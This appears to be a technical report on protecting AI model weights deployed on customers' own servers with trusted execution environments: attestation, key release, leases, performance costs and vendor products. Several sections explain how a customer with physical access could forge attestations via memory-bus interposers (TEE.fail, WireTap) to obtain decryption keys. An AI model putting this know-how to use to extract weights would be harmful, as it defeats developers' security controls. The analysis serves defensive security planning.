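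NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* uses software from Fortanix, a security company, to check attestations and manage keys. The software can run as a cloud service or on the customer's premises. The developer controls the policy for the model's key, while the customer controls the infrastructure and its availability. This division should stop the hospital from changing the policy to release the key to its own software, but the hospital can still unplug the key manager's outside connection. NVIDIA's threat model excludes a compromised key-release administrator, so a developer that gave this job to the hospital's staff would be relying on their honesty.

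Intel lets customers check GPU evidence with a local verifier, but the verifier still gets its reference values from NVIDIA's online service. NVIDIA therefore tells operators of air-gapped sites to store this data in advance. A stored copy doesn't include certificate revocations issued after it was made.

Stored attestation data may help with revocation because it expires. NVIDIA's acceptance tests require attestation to fail if the supporting data has expired, so a customer that never refreshed it would eventually be unable to restart the model. This would work as a crude, unintended lease. The chip makers set the expiry date for their own purposes, the verifier needs a trustworthy clock to enforce it, and expiry wouldn't affect a server that stays on.

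### Why refusing a key doesn't stop a running session

NVIDIA calls the attestation handshake "typically a one-time startup event". Once the weights are in protected memory, the GPUs can answer requests without attesting again or getting the key again, so refusing to release the key has no effect until the next restart.

The developer can't log in and stop the model either. The isolation that keeps the hospital out of the VM also keeps the developer out, and the recommended image has remote login disabled. The hospital's operator decides when to shut the machine down. A power cut, a crash or a firmware update would end the session and force a new key request, but a hospital with backup power could put off planned restarts for months. If it has five servers, each one stops only at its own next restart, so the last could keep running long after the first has stopped.

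Systems commonly perform attestation only once, at startup. NVFlare is NVIDIA's toolkit for training models across several organisations. Its *IP Protection Security Architecture with FLARE and Confidential Computing* assumes that a check by the CPU at boot is enough to establish trust and leaves continuing checks to the application. The weaknesses CENSUS found include the lack of a way to revoke keys stored inside the VM.

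Checking a TEE once makes sense for keeping secrets, because a TEE that was genuine when it booted, and whose software nobody can change from outside, is probably still genuine a month later. Revocation is harder because the customer can lose permission to use the model while the machine stays the same.

Attesting more often would help only if the software acted on the result. In the Fortanix setup, operators monitor regular attestation signals called heartbeats. When a heartbeat is missing, they can tell that a VM has stopped or lost its connection. Revoking the model also requires code inside the VM that detects when nobody has renewed its permission and then erases the weights.

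### Putting a lease inside the sealed software

Because the developer builds the inference server, they can include code that enforces a lease. The key-release service would send the lease with the key. If the lease expired without being renewed, the code would have to clear the weights from both GPU and CPU memory.

The hospital can't simply remove this check, as it could an ordinary license check, because that would change the image's fingerprint and the key-release service would not send the key. The lease still needs a clock that the host can't slow down.

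The lease has to be in the image from the start. If the developer ships version 1 without a lease and adds one in version 2, the developer can reject version 1's fingerprint, but a VM already running version 1 won't attest again until it restarts. The hospital could avoid the lease for as long as it kept that VM running.

NVIDIA's *Limitations and Open Questions* mostly covers the work of running such a system. The developer has to build, secure, sign and update a complete operating system image, and customers with many servers need custom tools to manage the VMs. The list does not include sessions that continue after the developer has withdrawn permission, and the published test for a disabled key covers only startup. A developer that follows the blueprint should therefore design its own lease and test that it erases the weights.

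The extra work also affects how often a developer will update the software. Every fix to a driver or the inference server produces new fingerprints, which someone has to approve before the key-release service will accept them. A developer with many customers on different hardware might have to maintain several approved versions at once, and customers can still start any old version that remains on the approved list.

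### How much the protection slows the model

Running a model inside attested hardware slows it down, mainly because the CPU and GPUs have to encrypt the data they exchange. Tests on Blackwell GPUs suggest the slowdown is small when the software is well configured. A large slowdown would give customers a good reason to demand unencrypted weights, which the developer has no technical way to revoke.

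NVIDIA ran Qwen 3.5, a model with 397 billion weights, on an HGX B300 server inside an Intel TDX virtual machine. It compared runs with protection on and off and kept everything else the same. It varied the load from 4 to 256 simultaneous requests:

| Prompt length | Answer length | Loss of throughput, by load | Average over seven loads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 tokens | 1,024 tokens | 2.0% to 7.5% | 4.9% |
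| 8,192 tokens | 1,024 tokens | 1.0% to 3.6% | 2.8% |

Throughput here is the number of tokens each GPU produces per second. NVIDIA advertises 98% of normal performance, which is close to the better end of these results.

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports paired tests run for the company Confidential.ai on a server with Intel Xeon 6767P processors and eight B200 GPUs. Turning on confidential computing reduced the throughput of MiniMax-M2.7, a model with 229 billion weights, by about 1.5% on four GPUs and about 3% on eight, where more GPUs have to exchange encrypted data at each step. With short answers of 256 tokens, the loss on eight GPUs was about 14%.

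The same researchers found much larger losses with standard software. A small model, Qwen3-8B, lost 34% to 39% of its throughput on one GPU. Normally, the server copies each finished token back to the CPU while the GPU works on the next one. In confidential mode, the GPU had to wait for each copy to finish. NVIDIA's patches moved the copying to a separate worker. In a test of a different model with these patches, the loss was within 1% at every load.

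A hospital that ran into the larger slowdown couldn't install these patches itself, because changing the inference server would change its fingerprint. The hospital would depend on the developer to release and approve a faster image.

Restarts are slower too. Asad and Grunseid measured CPU-to-GPU transfers at 3.5 gigabytes per second with protection and 51.6 without. At those speeds, a terabyte of weights would take nearly five minutes to load over a single link, instead of about twenty seconds. They did not measure how long attestation or starting the VM takes. Even so, a developer without a working lease could probably ask its customers to accept a nightly restart, which would give the developer a daily chance to refuse the key. The sealed software would still have to force the restart, because an uncooperative customer would skip it.

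### Who holds the keys in commercial products

Cohere, which develops models for businesses, uses the same hardware to protect customers' data in an encrypted service called Model Vault. The threats listed in Cohere's *Security Model* include insiders at the cloud provider or at Cohere who try to read that data. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* explains that the TEE generates the keys for encrypting requests and never shares them with Cohere. The customer's software verifies the attestation before it sends any data. These keys protect the customer's prompts from the developer, so they have no role in revoking the weights.

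Google's Gemini is closer to the hospital example because Google wants to protect the weights on machines outside its data centres. SiliconANGLE's *Gemini AI lands on Google Distributed Cloud for secure on-premises adoption* (2025) reports that Google made Gemini generally available in August 2025 for air-gapped installations of Google Distributed Cloud, its system for customers' data centres. A connected version was then in preview. Google Cloud's *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API documentation* says the connected version runs on dedicated hardware that Google manages, linked to the customer's local network. Because Google helps manage these machines, it may have ways to stop a model that it would not have at an air-gapped site.

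In April 2026 Cirrascale, a company that rents out AI computing, announced a smaller product, a single server that runs Gemini without any connection to Google. Dell makes the server, which has eight NVIDIA GPUs, and Google certifies it. Most of the public detail comes from an interview with Cirrascale's chief executive, Dave Driggers, in VentureBeat's *Google’s Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server* (2026), so it is the seller's own account.

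Driggers said that either Cirrascale or the customer owns the hardware and that the machine is "completely outside of Google". The model stays in volatile memory, which loses its contents when the power goes off. To install a new version of Gemini, the customer can connect the machine to Google over a private link. For customers that can never connect, Cirrascale delivers a new server with the new model and wipes the old server.

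Demand for fully disconnected systems continues. Lagonsin (2026) reports in *Google adds AI & partner tools to air-gapped cloud* that Google's October update lets defence and intelligence users search their own text, audio and video with Gemini inside an air-gapped site.

### What happens after a power cut or an expired license?

Driggers said that "as soon as the power is off, the model is gone", and VentureBeat adds that the model is not on persistent storage. If the appliance keeps no copy, a power cut at an air-gapped site would leave it with nothing to reload, and the customer would have to connect to Google or wait for another server. That would give Google a strong form of revocation, since any customer it refused to help would lose the model at the first power failure. It would also be a serious drawback for customers such as banks and hospitals, which could lose the model for days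 after a brief electrical fault.

The appliance might instead keep encrypted weights on a disk and only the decrypted copy in volatile memory, which NVIDIA's blueprint allows. If something on the site released the key, the machine could restart without a connection, but then switching it off and on would not revoke anything. It is unclear from the interview which of these designs Cirrascale uses, and the difference matters more for revocation than anything else about the product.

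License expiry is just as unclear. Driggers described prices per user, per token or per appliance, and Dell's *A Partnership Made for Data Control* advertised a single license for each server, but these terms don't show what the machine does when the customer stops paying. The description of air-gapped deployment on Cirrascale's product page doesn't cover expired licenses or restarts, and Driggers didn't discuss a lease in the interview. The appliance may have a lease, but a buyer or a regulator can't assume so from these accounts.

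Replacing servers gives Google little control over an old one that has no lease, especially since Cirrascale lets customers buy the hardware outright.

The appliance has an automatic lockout for tampering. According to Driggers, if someone violates the confidential-computing protections, the machine turns off, loses the model and records a marker. It then has to go back to Cirrascale, Dell or Google. This is a good defence against a rogue insider, because a failed attempt would disable a server that colleagues are using. It is less useful for ordinary revocation. Driggers describes the trigger as on-site tampering, so a customer that stops paying but leaves the machine alone wouldn't set it off.

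VentureBeat writes that even physical possession of Cirrascale's appliance doesn't give access to the model. This claim goes further than NVIDIA's promise for its own design, which excludes physical attacks. Cohere also lists attacks that need deep physical access as a remaining risk. Cirrascale's appliance would need to detect such an attack before the attacker obtained the weights or a key. Driggers described what the machine does after it detects tampering, but not how it detects tampering.

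## Can a customer who owns the machine get the weights out?

A customer with enough skill and unsupervised access to its own server can probably get the weights out of a sealed model. Researchers have used cheap equipment to steal attestation keys from current server chips, and anyone holding such a key could trick a key-release service into sending the key that decrypts the weights. None of their published attacks targeted a commercial sealed model, so it is still an inference that this method would work on one.

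### Designed for a tenant in someone else's data centre

Server TEEs come from cloud computing, where a bank that rents a virtual machine, for example, wants to keep its data from the cloud company's administrators and from the hypervisor, the software that runs the virtual machines. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to AMD's version, notes that the same company usually owns the hardware and runs the hypervisor. The design is meant to protect data even if that company misuses the hypervisor, but it relies on the company to stop anyone from tampering with the running machine.

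That trust is reasonable in a cloud. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) argues that a cloud company that attacked its own servers would lose far more in reputation and future revenue than it could gain.

When a hospital hosts a developer's model in its own building, it controls both the machine's software and physical access to the machine. The trusted execution environment (TEE) still protects the weights from the hospital's software, but its makers rely on the machine's owner to prevent physical attacks, and in this case the attacker may be the hospital itself.

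NVIDIA promises that a developer keeps "exclusive control of model weights" when a customer runs the model on its own premises, but NVIDIA's threat model excludes physical attacks. The promise therefore holds only if the customer does not physically attack the hardware. In Wombatech's *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025), a repost of an Ars Technica article, the security researcher HD Moore warns that organisations running TEEs on their own premises may not realise that physical attacks are out of scope.

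Attestation doesn't show whether a machine is in a guarded data centre or on a workbench. *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025) notes that it carries no information about who hosts the machine. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a review by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, gives the example of Google's confidential VMs. Google publishes their firmware, so the engineer could run it in a basement and get an attestation that looks just like one from Google's data centre.

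### Why encrypted memory can still leak

A server's main memory sits on modules outside the processor, so data travels between them over a set of wires called the memory bus. The processor encrypts the data before sending it. On current servers this encryption is deterministic, meaning that the same data written to the same address under the same key always produces the same encrypted result.

Someone who watches the bus for long enough can see when encrypted values repeat and gradually build a dictionary that matches them to the real ones. This is hopeless for random data, because each 16-byte block has 2^128 possible values. But cryptographic programs often read from a short list of values, and the order of those reads can reveal a secret key.

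Intel (2026) says its server chips fully protect the secrecy of memory against software attacks but only partially against physical ones. They do not protect against a physical attacker who puts old memory contents back. According to Intel, the encryption keeps data secret from someone who sees the encrypted memory once, for example after a reset, but not from someone who sees it change.

The chip makers accepted this weakness to protect more memory. Chuang, Seto and colleagues explain in *TEE.fail* that an earlier version of Intel's SGX, made for personal computers, had stronger encryption but covered only 512 megabytes. The server version covers up to a terabyte. A large language model wouldn't fit in 512 megabytes.

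### What TEE.fail showed

Chuang and colleagues disclosed TEE.fail, an attack on secure enclaves, on October 28, 2025, and later summarised it in a poster for the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. The attacker fits an interposer, a small device that records traffic, between a memory module and its slot. Schneier (2025) relays in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that the attacker also needs control of the operating system's kernel. A customer that hosts its own server has both the physical access and the kernel control, neither of which a cloud tenant has.

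Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. Chuang and colleagues built theirs for under $1,000 from second-hand parts, using tweezers and a simple soldering iron. Accounts of the time needed range from three minutes in the article Schneier quotes to about fifteen in the Ritual engineer's review. With either time, a developer would have reason to worry about a rogue insider on a night shift as well as a hostile customer. The price covers only equipment, though. The group also had to work out how Intel's chips spread data across memory modules and make protected programs run in step with its recorder, which took expertise that most hospitals don't have but could hire.

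The researchers' main result was stealing attestation keys from fully patched Intel machines, which Intel's own checks rated "UpToDate", the highest level of trust. With a stolen key, they could sign an attestation for software running outside any TEE. One forgery listed nonsensical software fingerprints and still passed Intel's signature checks. A careful verifier would have rejected those fingerprints, but a forger could copy the approved ones.

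Forged attestation defeated NVIDIA's protection too. The researchers took a genuine GPU attestation from a different computer and presented it as their own. Two applications, one of them a front end for a language model, then passed NVIDIA's attestation while running without TEE protection. Composite attestation should prevent this by tying the GPU to a protected CPU, but it fails if the CPU's evidence is forged.

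The group also stole secrets from running TEEs without using an attestation key. It took a private key from Secret, a blockchain network that runs programs inside SGX, and used that key to obtain the network's master key. On AMD's Zen 5 chips, it extracted signing keys from standard cryptographic software inside a confidential VM. Those chips can hide encrypted memory from the hypervisor, but not from a device on the memory bus.

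Two related attacks on DDR4, an older type of memory, appeared about a month before TEE.fail. WireTap extracted an SGX signing key in under 45 minutes with equipment costing less than $1,000, and Battering RAM, according to SecurityWeek, needed a device costing about $50. TEE.fail extended the threat to DDR5, the memory in current servers. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists the company's fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and the newer Xeon 6 among the affected platforms. Asad and Grunseid ran their speed tests on a server with eight B200 GPUs and Xeon 6 processors, so the attack affects the class of hardware on which customers would run sealed models.

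### From a stolen signing key to readable weights

Suppose a hospital in good standing has stolen an attestation key. It could sign a statement that the developer's approved software is running inside a TEE, when the request actually comes from the hospital's own program on an ordinary machine. The random number in the verifier's challenge wouldn't prevent this, because the hospital can sign a new attestation for each challenge. The key-release service would then send the key to the encrypted weights, and the hospital could decrypt them.

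The developer might not notice. Its log would show an approved machine starting approved software, much like an ordinary restart.

WireTap came close to demonstrating this by using a forged attestation to join Secret's test network and obtain the seed from which the network derives its secrets. The key to a sealed model's weights could be obtained in a similar way if a service releases it to any machine whose attestation passes its check.

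Chuang and colleagues list blockchain services and small applications as targets, not commercial sealed models. The International AI Safety Report found no confirmed weight theft, but that offers little reassurance about sealed models on customers' premises, because they are new.

Weights are generally harder to extract after a customer's license is revoked. A forged attestation works only while the key-release service still accepts requests from that customer. Stealing the key from a running server also takes preparation, because fitting an interposer normally means switching the machine off, and a revoked customer couldn't get the key again after the restart. A hospital that first tries to extract the weights on the day it loses its license may therefore be too late, unless it has an on-site key manager that it can block from receiving the revocation. If it extracted them while its license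 was still valid, it would have a copy that the developer could no longer revoke and that could spread.

### Other ways to get at the weights

An attacker can sometimes get the weights without a key. Unmitigated Risk's timeline of broken TEEs lists HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that extracted model weights by observing encrypted memory. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (2026) cites other laboratory work that recovered weights by causing memory faults or monitoring the connection between the CPU and the GPU. Some of these attacks would be harder on a current sealed model because the CPU-GPU connection is now encrypted.

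An attacker could also target the GPU's memory. *CloakLM* (2026) argues that confidential computing protects data as it moves between components but does little to stop an attacker from reconstructing a model from weights already in GPU memory. Serving software makes this easier by keeping the weights in large continuous blocks and reading them in a predictable order. CloakLM scatters and reorders the blocks, which may slow an attacker down, but it is meant to complement a TEE and can't replace one.

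Some customers may not need to open the machine. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) describes a software-only attack on AMD's EPYC Milan, the first generation of chips with SEV-SNP. The attack extracts the root secret from which each chip derives its attestation keys. The attacker can then forge attestations for any firmware version, including versions newer than the flawed one. The attack requires full control of the host and the ability to replace its firmware. The usual threat model for confidential computing covers this kind of attacker, so AMD can't dismiss the attack as a physical one. A developer can refuse to release keys to Milan machines if it is willing to turn away customers who own them.

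### What the chip makers replied

Intel responded to TEE.fail by repeating that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD gives the same answer in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and says it does not plan any mitigations. Schneier objects that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves [TEEs] are supposed to secure against". The companies' technical papers support their position on scope, but Schneier's is closer to what a developer needs when it ships weights to a customer.

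A vendor may still fix a flaw that its threat model excludes. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes a different attack that needs physical access, which AMD patched in firmware in December 2025 even though it fell outside the threat model. But Intel has told Chuang and colleagues that no update to a chip's internal code can change its memory encryption, so existing chips will remain exposed to bus attacks for as long as people use them.

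New chips could use encryption that varies with every write, as the old SGX did, but this reduces speed and takes up memory. Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, considers it unrealistic to wait for a robust hardware fix.

### Lists of approved chips

Chuang and colleagues suggest releasing secrets only to individual CPUs known to be in physically secure places. Intel and others have been working on ways to do this. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) proposes a standard certificate that ties one machine's identity to a named owner. The signer can be the owner, a cloud company or a fleet manager. A verifier compares the identity in the certificate with the one in the machine's attestation. Benny_Intel, a moderator on Intel's support forum, has announced a first tool for reading those identities.

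Sakurai's TEE Anchor uses the same idea for chips from Intel, AMD and Arm, and adds about five milliseconds to an attestation check on Intel machines. It works even if an attacker has stolen an attestation key from another machine, because the chip maker's certificate ties that key to the chip it came from. But Sakurai assumes that the attacker can't touch the machines on the list. A hospital can attack its own server, which is on the list because the developer approved it.

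A list still makes the hospital's job harder, because it has to risk the server it depends on. Without a list, any genuine chip of an approved type would be accepted, so the hospital could buy a second-hand processor and take its time extracting the attestation key, without ever opening the server that runs the model. The list is therefore most useful when combined with a lock on that server.

The developer also has to know where each chip has been. In *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform* (Elod), a user of Intel's forum points out that someone could steal a key months or years before a machine goes into service. Buying new chips directly from the manufacturer reduces this risk. The owner of an Intel machine can also do a factory reset, which gives the machine a new identity, before the developer adds it to the list.

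### Proof that a machine is in a known data centre

Proof of location also links the attestation to a particular company's building. Rezabek and colleagues combine the chip maker's evidence with evidence from a TPM that the cloud provider has certified, and check that both come from the same physical machine. This prevents an attacker from running a program at home while presenting a certificate from a reputable data centre.

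The method works because the cloud company is a disinterested third party that both sides trust. Secret Labs, which develops technology for the Secret network, relied on the same reasoning after TEE.fail when it told its customers that physical access was "essentially impossible" in its cloud environments. Even if that's true of a guarded cloud site, it gives a developer no assurance about a hospital's server room, because the hospital has the keys.

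If the hospital certified the server's location itself, the certificate wouldn't help the developer, because it would only confirm that the server is in the hospital's building, where the developer expects an attack. Location checks would still detect a server that someone had moved or stolen, or a request from an unapproved site, but they can't show whether the hospital's own technician has opened the case.

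An outside witness helps only a little. The Proof of Cloud alliance, which several blockchain projects support, sends people to confirm that a particular chip is under a particular provider's control. According to the Ritual engineer's review, this takes a separate check for every CPU and doesn't scale well. A cloud provider's guards also protect the machine after the witness leaves, but nobody independent stays to guard the one in the hospital.

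The hospital could restore the missing third party by putting its server in a neutral commercial data centre whose owner agrees not to let either side open the machine alone. This could suit a customer that wants dedicated hardware or predictable bills, but it wouldn't suit one that can't let its records leave the building. Customers with that restriction are a large part of the market for self-hosted models.

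### Enclosures that erase the key

A tamper-responding enclosure is designed to detect when someone opens the machine and to erase its secrets before the intruder can reach them. Banks keep payment keys in small devices of this kind, called hardware security modules. A typical design surrounds the circuits with a fine mesh of wires. Drilling or cutting the mesh breaks an electrical connection, which causes a battery-powered sensor to erase the keys even if the machine is unplugged.

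This works better in a customer's building than proof of location, because it doesn't depend on anyone there being honest. It also targets the step TEE.fail requires, attaching a device to the memory bus. If the sensor works, trying to attach one destroys the key and leaves only an encrypted file.

Such an enclosure is harder to build for an AI server than for a payment module. A server with eight GPUs gives off several kilowatts of heat, so air or liquid has to pass through the case, and technicians need to replace failed parts. Protecting only the CPU and its memory would be simpler but would leave the GPUs and their connections exposed. A false alarm would also stop the hospital's model until someone from the developer came to restore it. Developers may therefore set the sensors to tolerate knocks and heat, which makes them more likely to miss an attack.

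A developer cannot judge how much protection the tamper lockout adds in a product such as Cirrascale's Gemini appliance until outside specialists have tried to break into it. An enclosure also would not stop a software-only attack like Shen and Qin's, and it protects the weights only if the key-release service rejects every chip outside an approved enclosure. Otherwise the hospital could leave the enclosure untouched and use a different chip to forge an attestation.

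### Can inspections catch extraction?

Elod asked on Intel's forum whether physically auditing a machine and then locking it away would be enough to trust its keys. An audit before delivery makes sense because the developer can check the hardware, reset its identity and apply numbered seals. Later inspections are less reliable because an attacker can remove an interposer after taking what they need, and an inspector who arrives a month later may find an ordinary server. Broken seals would show that someone had opened the case, but a technician replacing a faulty memory module would break them too.

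Regular inspections should deter insiders, who risk their jobs if a seal is broken on their shift. But a hostile customer can delay the inspection, blame the damage on maintenance, or refuse entry. By the time an inspector finds proof of tampering, the weights may already be on another machine.

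## What happens to revocation when the trusted hardware turns out to be vulnerable?

A key-release service sends the key to any machine whose attestation passes. When somebody finds a flaw in a TEE, some of those machines can no longer keep the weights secret, and the developer needs a way to tell which ones.

Chip makers handle vulnerabilities through TCB recovery. The trusted computing base (TCB) is the hardware, firmware and software that must work correctly for a TEE to be secure. The chip maker issues a patch and then makes unpatched machines fail attestation. A hospital that ignores the patch can't get the key the next time it starts a sealed model.

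### How a TCB recovery works

Each updatable part of the TCB has a security version number. According to Scott_R_Intel, in *Intel® Provisioning Certification Service (PCS) Changes*, a post on Intel's support forum, Intel may raise this number when it fixes a security flaw in a CPU's microcode, the updatable instructions inside the chip. The machine's attestation includes the version numbers, so a verifier can check whether the fix is in place. A recovery on a hospital's Intel server would go roughly like this:

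1. Intel discloses the flaw and releases a patch.
2. The hospital installs the patch. Its attestations now carry the higher version number, and the hospital gets a new certificate for the machine.
3. Intel signs and publishes new reference data. Fortanix describes this data as a summary of which security updates exist and which versions are insecure.
4. The verifier downloads the data and compares it with the hospital's attestation. A patched machine can get the result "UpToDate", while an unpatched one gets "OutOfDate".
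5. The key-release service applies the developer's policy. If the policy requires an up-to-date machine, an unpatched server gets no key.

The last step is the developer's choice. Intel supplies the result, but the developer can release the key to an out-of-date machine anyway.

The new certificate matters because an attacker may have used the flaw to steal the machine's attestation key. Under Intel's *SGX PCK Certificate CRL Spec 1.4*, each certificate covers one machine at one TCB level. A strict verifier therefore rejects a key stolen at the old level, because its certificate shows that the machine is out of date. A new certificate doesn't help against TEE.fail, which takes keys from fully patched machines.

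After researchers found that some AMD CPUs did not properly verify microcode patches, AMD issued an update. A confidential VM can use its attestation report to check that the host has installed the update.

A recovery doesn't help if the hospital extracted the weights before the patch came out, and it doesn't by itself stop a server that is already running.

Some patches end the session as a side effect. Intel's *Trusted Computing Base Recovery Attestation* lists fixes that need a full restart and a new BIOS (the firmware that starts the computer). But Intel's recovery 21, from February 2026, replaces only the software module that runs TDX, and a host with the right support can install it without restarting. Avoiding the restart is better for the hospital's patients, but it removes one of the developer's few chances to stop the model.

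### The year between disclosure and enforcement

Intel publishes new reference data on the day it starts a recovery, but a verifier receives it only if it requests "early" data or a particular recovery by number. Otherwise, it gets "standard" data, which lags by twelve months.

| Intel recovery | New data available on request | New data becomes the default |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | May 13, 2025 | May 13, 2026 |
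| 20 | August 12, 2025 | August 12, 2026 |
| 21 (TDX only) | February 10, 2026 | February 10, 2027 |

In December 2026, a verifier on the default setting still checks machines against recovery 20, so a hospital that never installed the February fixes can pass as up to date until February 10, 2027. Recovery 21 covers flaws in TDX that let software read or write outside the proper bounds of memory.

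Caching can add another month. Intel's *Infrastructure Setup* requires operators of production systems to store reference data locally instead of requesting it for every attestation, and the data expires 30 days after download. A verifier that downloaded the old data on February 9, 2027 could use it until March 11, thirteen months after Intel disclosed the flaws.

Intel delays marking machines out of date because, it warns, doing so immediately could deny service to a large percentage of a company's users, many of whom would not have had time to update. Intel's older attestation service gave everyone the same grace period, which some software companies found too long and others too short. The present system lets each verifier decide how long the grace period should be.

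A year may be acceptable for a bank that rents machines from a cloud company it trusts to install patches. It is a poor default for a sealed model on a customer's premises, because the customer may delay the patch and may want the weights. During that year, the flaw is public and the customer can study it on its own server. A developer that keeps the default accepts this risk, perhaps unknowingly.

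The developer can choose a delay between zero and a full year by requesting early data and adding its own deadline. Intel describes two ways to do this. The developer can keep using the cached data until it expires, which allows up to about 30 days. Or it can use Intel's verification software, which returns the date associated with a machine's TCB level, to set a different deadline for each customer or program. A sensible policy might allow 60 days for a minor flaw and no delay for a flaw that lets the owner read the VM's memory.

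The developer can also require an intermediate version. If Intel started recovery 22 while a hospital was still testing it, the developer could request the data for recovery 21 by number. The early data would already require 22, and the default data might still accept 20.

### How long do honest customers need?

The right deadline depends on how quickly customers can get a patch. Van Schaik, Seto and colleagues measured this for *SoK*, their survey of attacks on Intel's SGX, by downloading every BIOS update they could find from six manufacturers. SGX assumes that the operating system may be hostile, so Intel distributed SGX security fixes through BIOS updates. The manufacturers had to test each product separately because a faulty BIOS update can damage the motherboard.

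The researchers found about 173,000 microcode updates, of which roughly 5,300 fixed a known, attestation-breaking flaw on a particular device for the first time. For six such flaws, they counted the days between public disclosure and the BIOS fix:

| Updates measured | Fastest manufacturer's median | Slowest manufacturer's median |
|---|---|---|
| Fixes for six SGX flaws | 25 days (HP) | 125 days (Lenovo) |
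| All Intel microcode | 37 days (HP and MSI) | 329 days (Lenovo) |

The second row overstates how long a customer waits for an urgent fix, because it includes updates unrelated to security and counts from the microcode's first appearance in any BIOS update. For the security fixes, the middle manufacturer had a median delay of 52 days. AMD microcode generally took longer, with medians from just over 70 days at MSI to 1,043 at Lenovo, although the researchers suspected that their method had inflated Lenovo's figure.

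A developer enforcing a 60-day deadline would cut off many honest customers whose manufacturer had not yet published a fix. At the slowest manufacturer, half the products still lacked one after four months. These numbers are optimistic because the researchers assumed that every product they counted as patchable had received its fix by the end of the survey. They could also measure only when an update became available, not when users installed it, and few users installed BIOS updates, which often had to be done manually.

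Developers of sealed models probably face shorter delays today. Intel now lets operators install some fixes through the operating system, and a developer with forty hospital customers can phone each of them. But somebody still has to schedule the work, and a hospital may reasonably refuse to restart a clinical system during a busy week.

### PowerDVD accepted outdated machines

CyberLink's PowerDVD, which plays ultra-high-definition Blu-ray discs on PCs, used SGX to protect the keys that decrypt the discs. Much like a developer with a sealed model, CyberLink sent decryption keys to machines its customers owned and relied on attestation to keep those customers from reading them.

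Requiring SGX already limited the number of PCs that could play the discs. If CyberLink had also rejected every machine without the latest BIOS, many paying customers would have lost the use of a working product. *SGX.Fail: How Stuff Gets eXposed*, the survey's companion website, explains that PowerDVD therefore accepted machines whose attestation marked them as out of date.

The researchers used a flaw that had been public for years to extract the attestation keys from an unpatched PC, then ran CyberLink's protected program outside SGX. CyberLink's server could not distinguish this copy from a genuine one and sent it the disc keys. Anyone with those keys could play the discs without SGX.

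SGX.Fail's attack on a commercial CyberLink product is the closest public precedent for stealing a sealed model with a forged attestation. CyberLink's key server delivered real decryption keys to a machine that had no working TEE. The attack didn't require new hardware research, because a fix already existed and CyberLink had chosen not to require it. SGX.Fail predicted that the company would keep trusting unpatched machines, since it could not make its customers keep updating their BIOS.

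A developer of sealed models can be stricter than CyberLink, because it has more to lose from one theft and its customers are organisations with IT staff. But it faces the same commercial pressure. Customers will complain as soon as it enforces a patch, and it may never find out if waiving the patch let one of them copy the weights.

### Secret stopped issuing keys

The Secret blockchain network had the opposite problem, because Intel's attestation service still approved vulnerable machines that the network needed to reject. Each machine on the network held the same master secret, called the consensus seed, inside SGX. On August 9, 2022, researchers published flaws that could expose the seed. Intel planned to complete its TCB recovery on March 7, 2023, almost seven months later.

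In the meantime, van Schaik and colleagues bought a vulnerable PC, joined the network by following the ordinary instructions, and extracted the seed, which could decrypt every private transaction made since that version of the network began.

After the researchers warned them, Secret's developers withdrew their own credential from Intel's attestation service on October 4, which stopped any new machine from joining, vulnerable or not. A month later they readmitted processor types that the flaws did not affect. Intel brought part of its recovery forward to November 29 but did not cover popular servers and desktops until January.

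The freeze worked like the emergency shutdown of key release in NVIDIA's blueprint and had the same limit. According to SGX.Fail, anyone who had registered a vulnerable machine before October 4 had an encrypted copy of the seed on it and could extract the seed later without connecting to the network. Secret's developers estimated that 4% of registered machines were potentially vulnerable, but the estimate did not include attackers who had deliberately hidden their machines.

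A sealed model has the same weakness if its TEE saves an encrypted copy of the key to disk so that the model can restart offline. After someone discovers a flaw, the developer can stop releasing keys but can't withdraw the copy on the hospital's disk. Keeping the key only in working memory avoids this.

van Schaik and colleagues recommend using several separate encryption keys instead of one master key, to limit what an attacker gains from a single break. That is good advice for a network with many users' data. It does less for an AI developer, because every customer's key unlocks a copy of the same weights.

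### Revoking a chip, a version or a generation

The remedy for a flaw depends on how many machines it affects and whether a patch can fix it.

| What loses trust | Typical reason | Who can withdraw trust | What an honest customer must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chip's attestation key | Somebody has stolen the key | Chip maker or developer | Usually replace the hardware |
| A firmware version | The version has a flaw that a patch fixes | Chip maker or developer | Install the patch |
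| A product generation | No patch can fix the flaw, or the chip maker has ended support | Chip maker or developer | Buy a newer machine |

To revoke a single chip, the chip maker adds the chip's certificate to a public list. Intel also registers a machine only if it is genuine and not revoked, so the owner of a revoked machine can't register it again. Revoking one chip affects nobody else, but someone has to discover that its key was stolen. A hospital that took the key from its own server would have no reason to tell Intel, so the stolen key would remain valid.

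Rejecting a firmware version doesn't require identifying the thief. Every machine on the old version has to update, including those whose owners did nothing wrong, and a trusted computing base (TCB) recovery allows updated machines to be accepted again.

Intel also stops supporting chip generations as they age. It first ends free updates for the general market, though it may offer extended servicing for a fee. Later, at the "end of servicing lifetime", it stops checking the chip for new flaws. Intel states that from the next TCB recovery, such a chip can't get a positive attestation result under the newest reference data. The change reaches verifiers that use the default data up to a year later.

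A hospital could therefore lose a sealed model because its server is too old, even though it has paid its bills and the server still works. This is a slow form of revocation that the developer didn't design and can't schedule. The developer could make an exception, but it would then be trusting hardware that nobody checks for flaws any more. Customers who expect a server to last eight or ten years should ask when the chip's servicing ends before they sign a long license.

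### How AMD ties its keys to firmware versions

A customer could try to avoid a recovery by reinstalling the old, flawed firmware. Early versions of AMD's memory protection were vulnerable to this because each chip signed all its attestations with one permanent key. An attacker could install old firmware, use its flaw to steal the key, and sign an attestation that listed the newest version.

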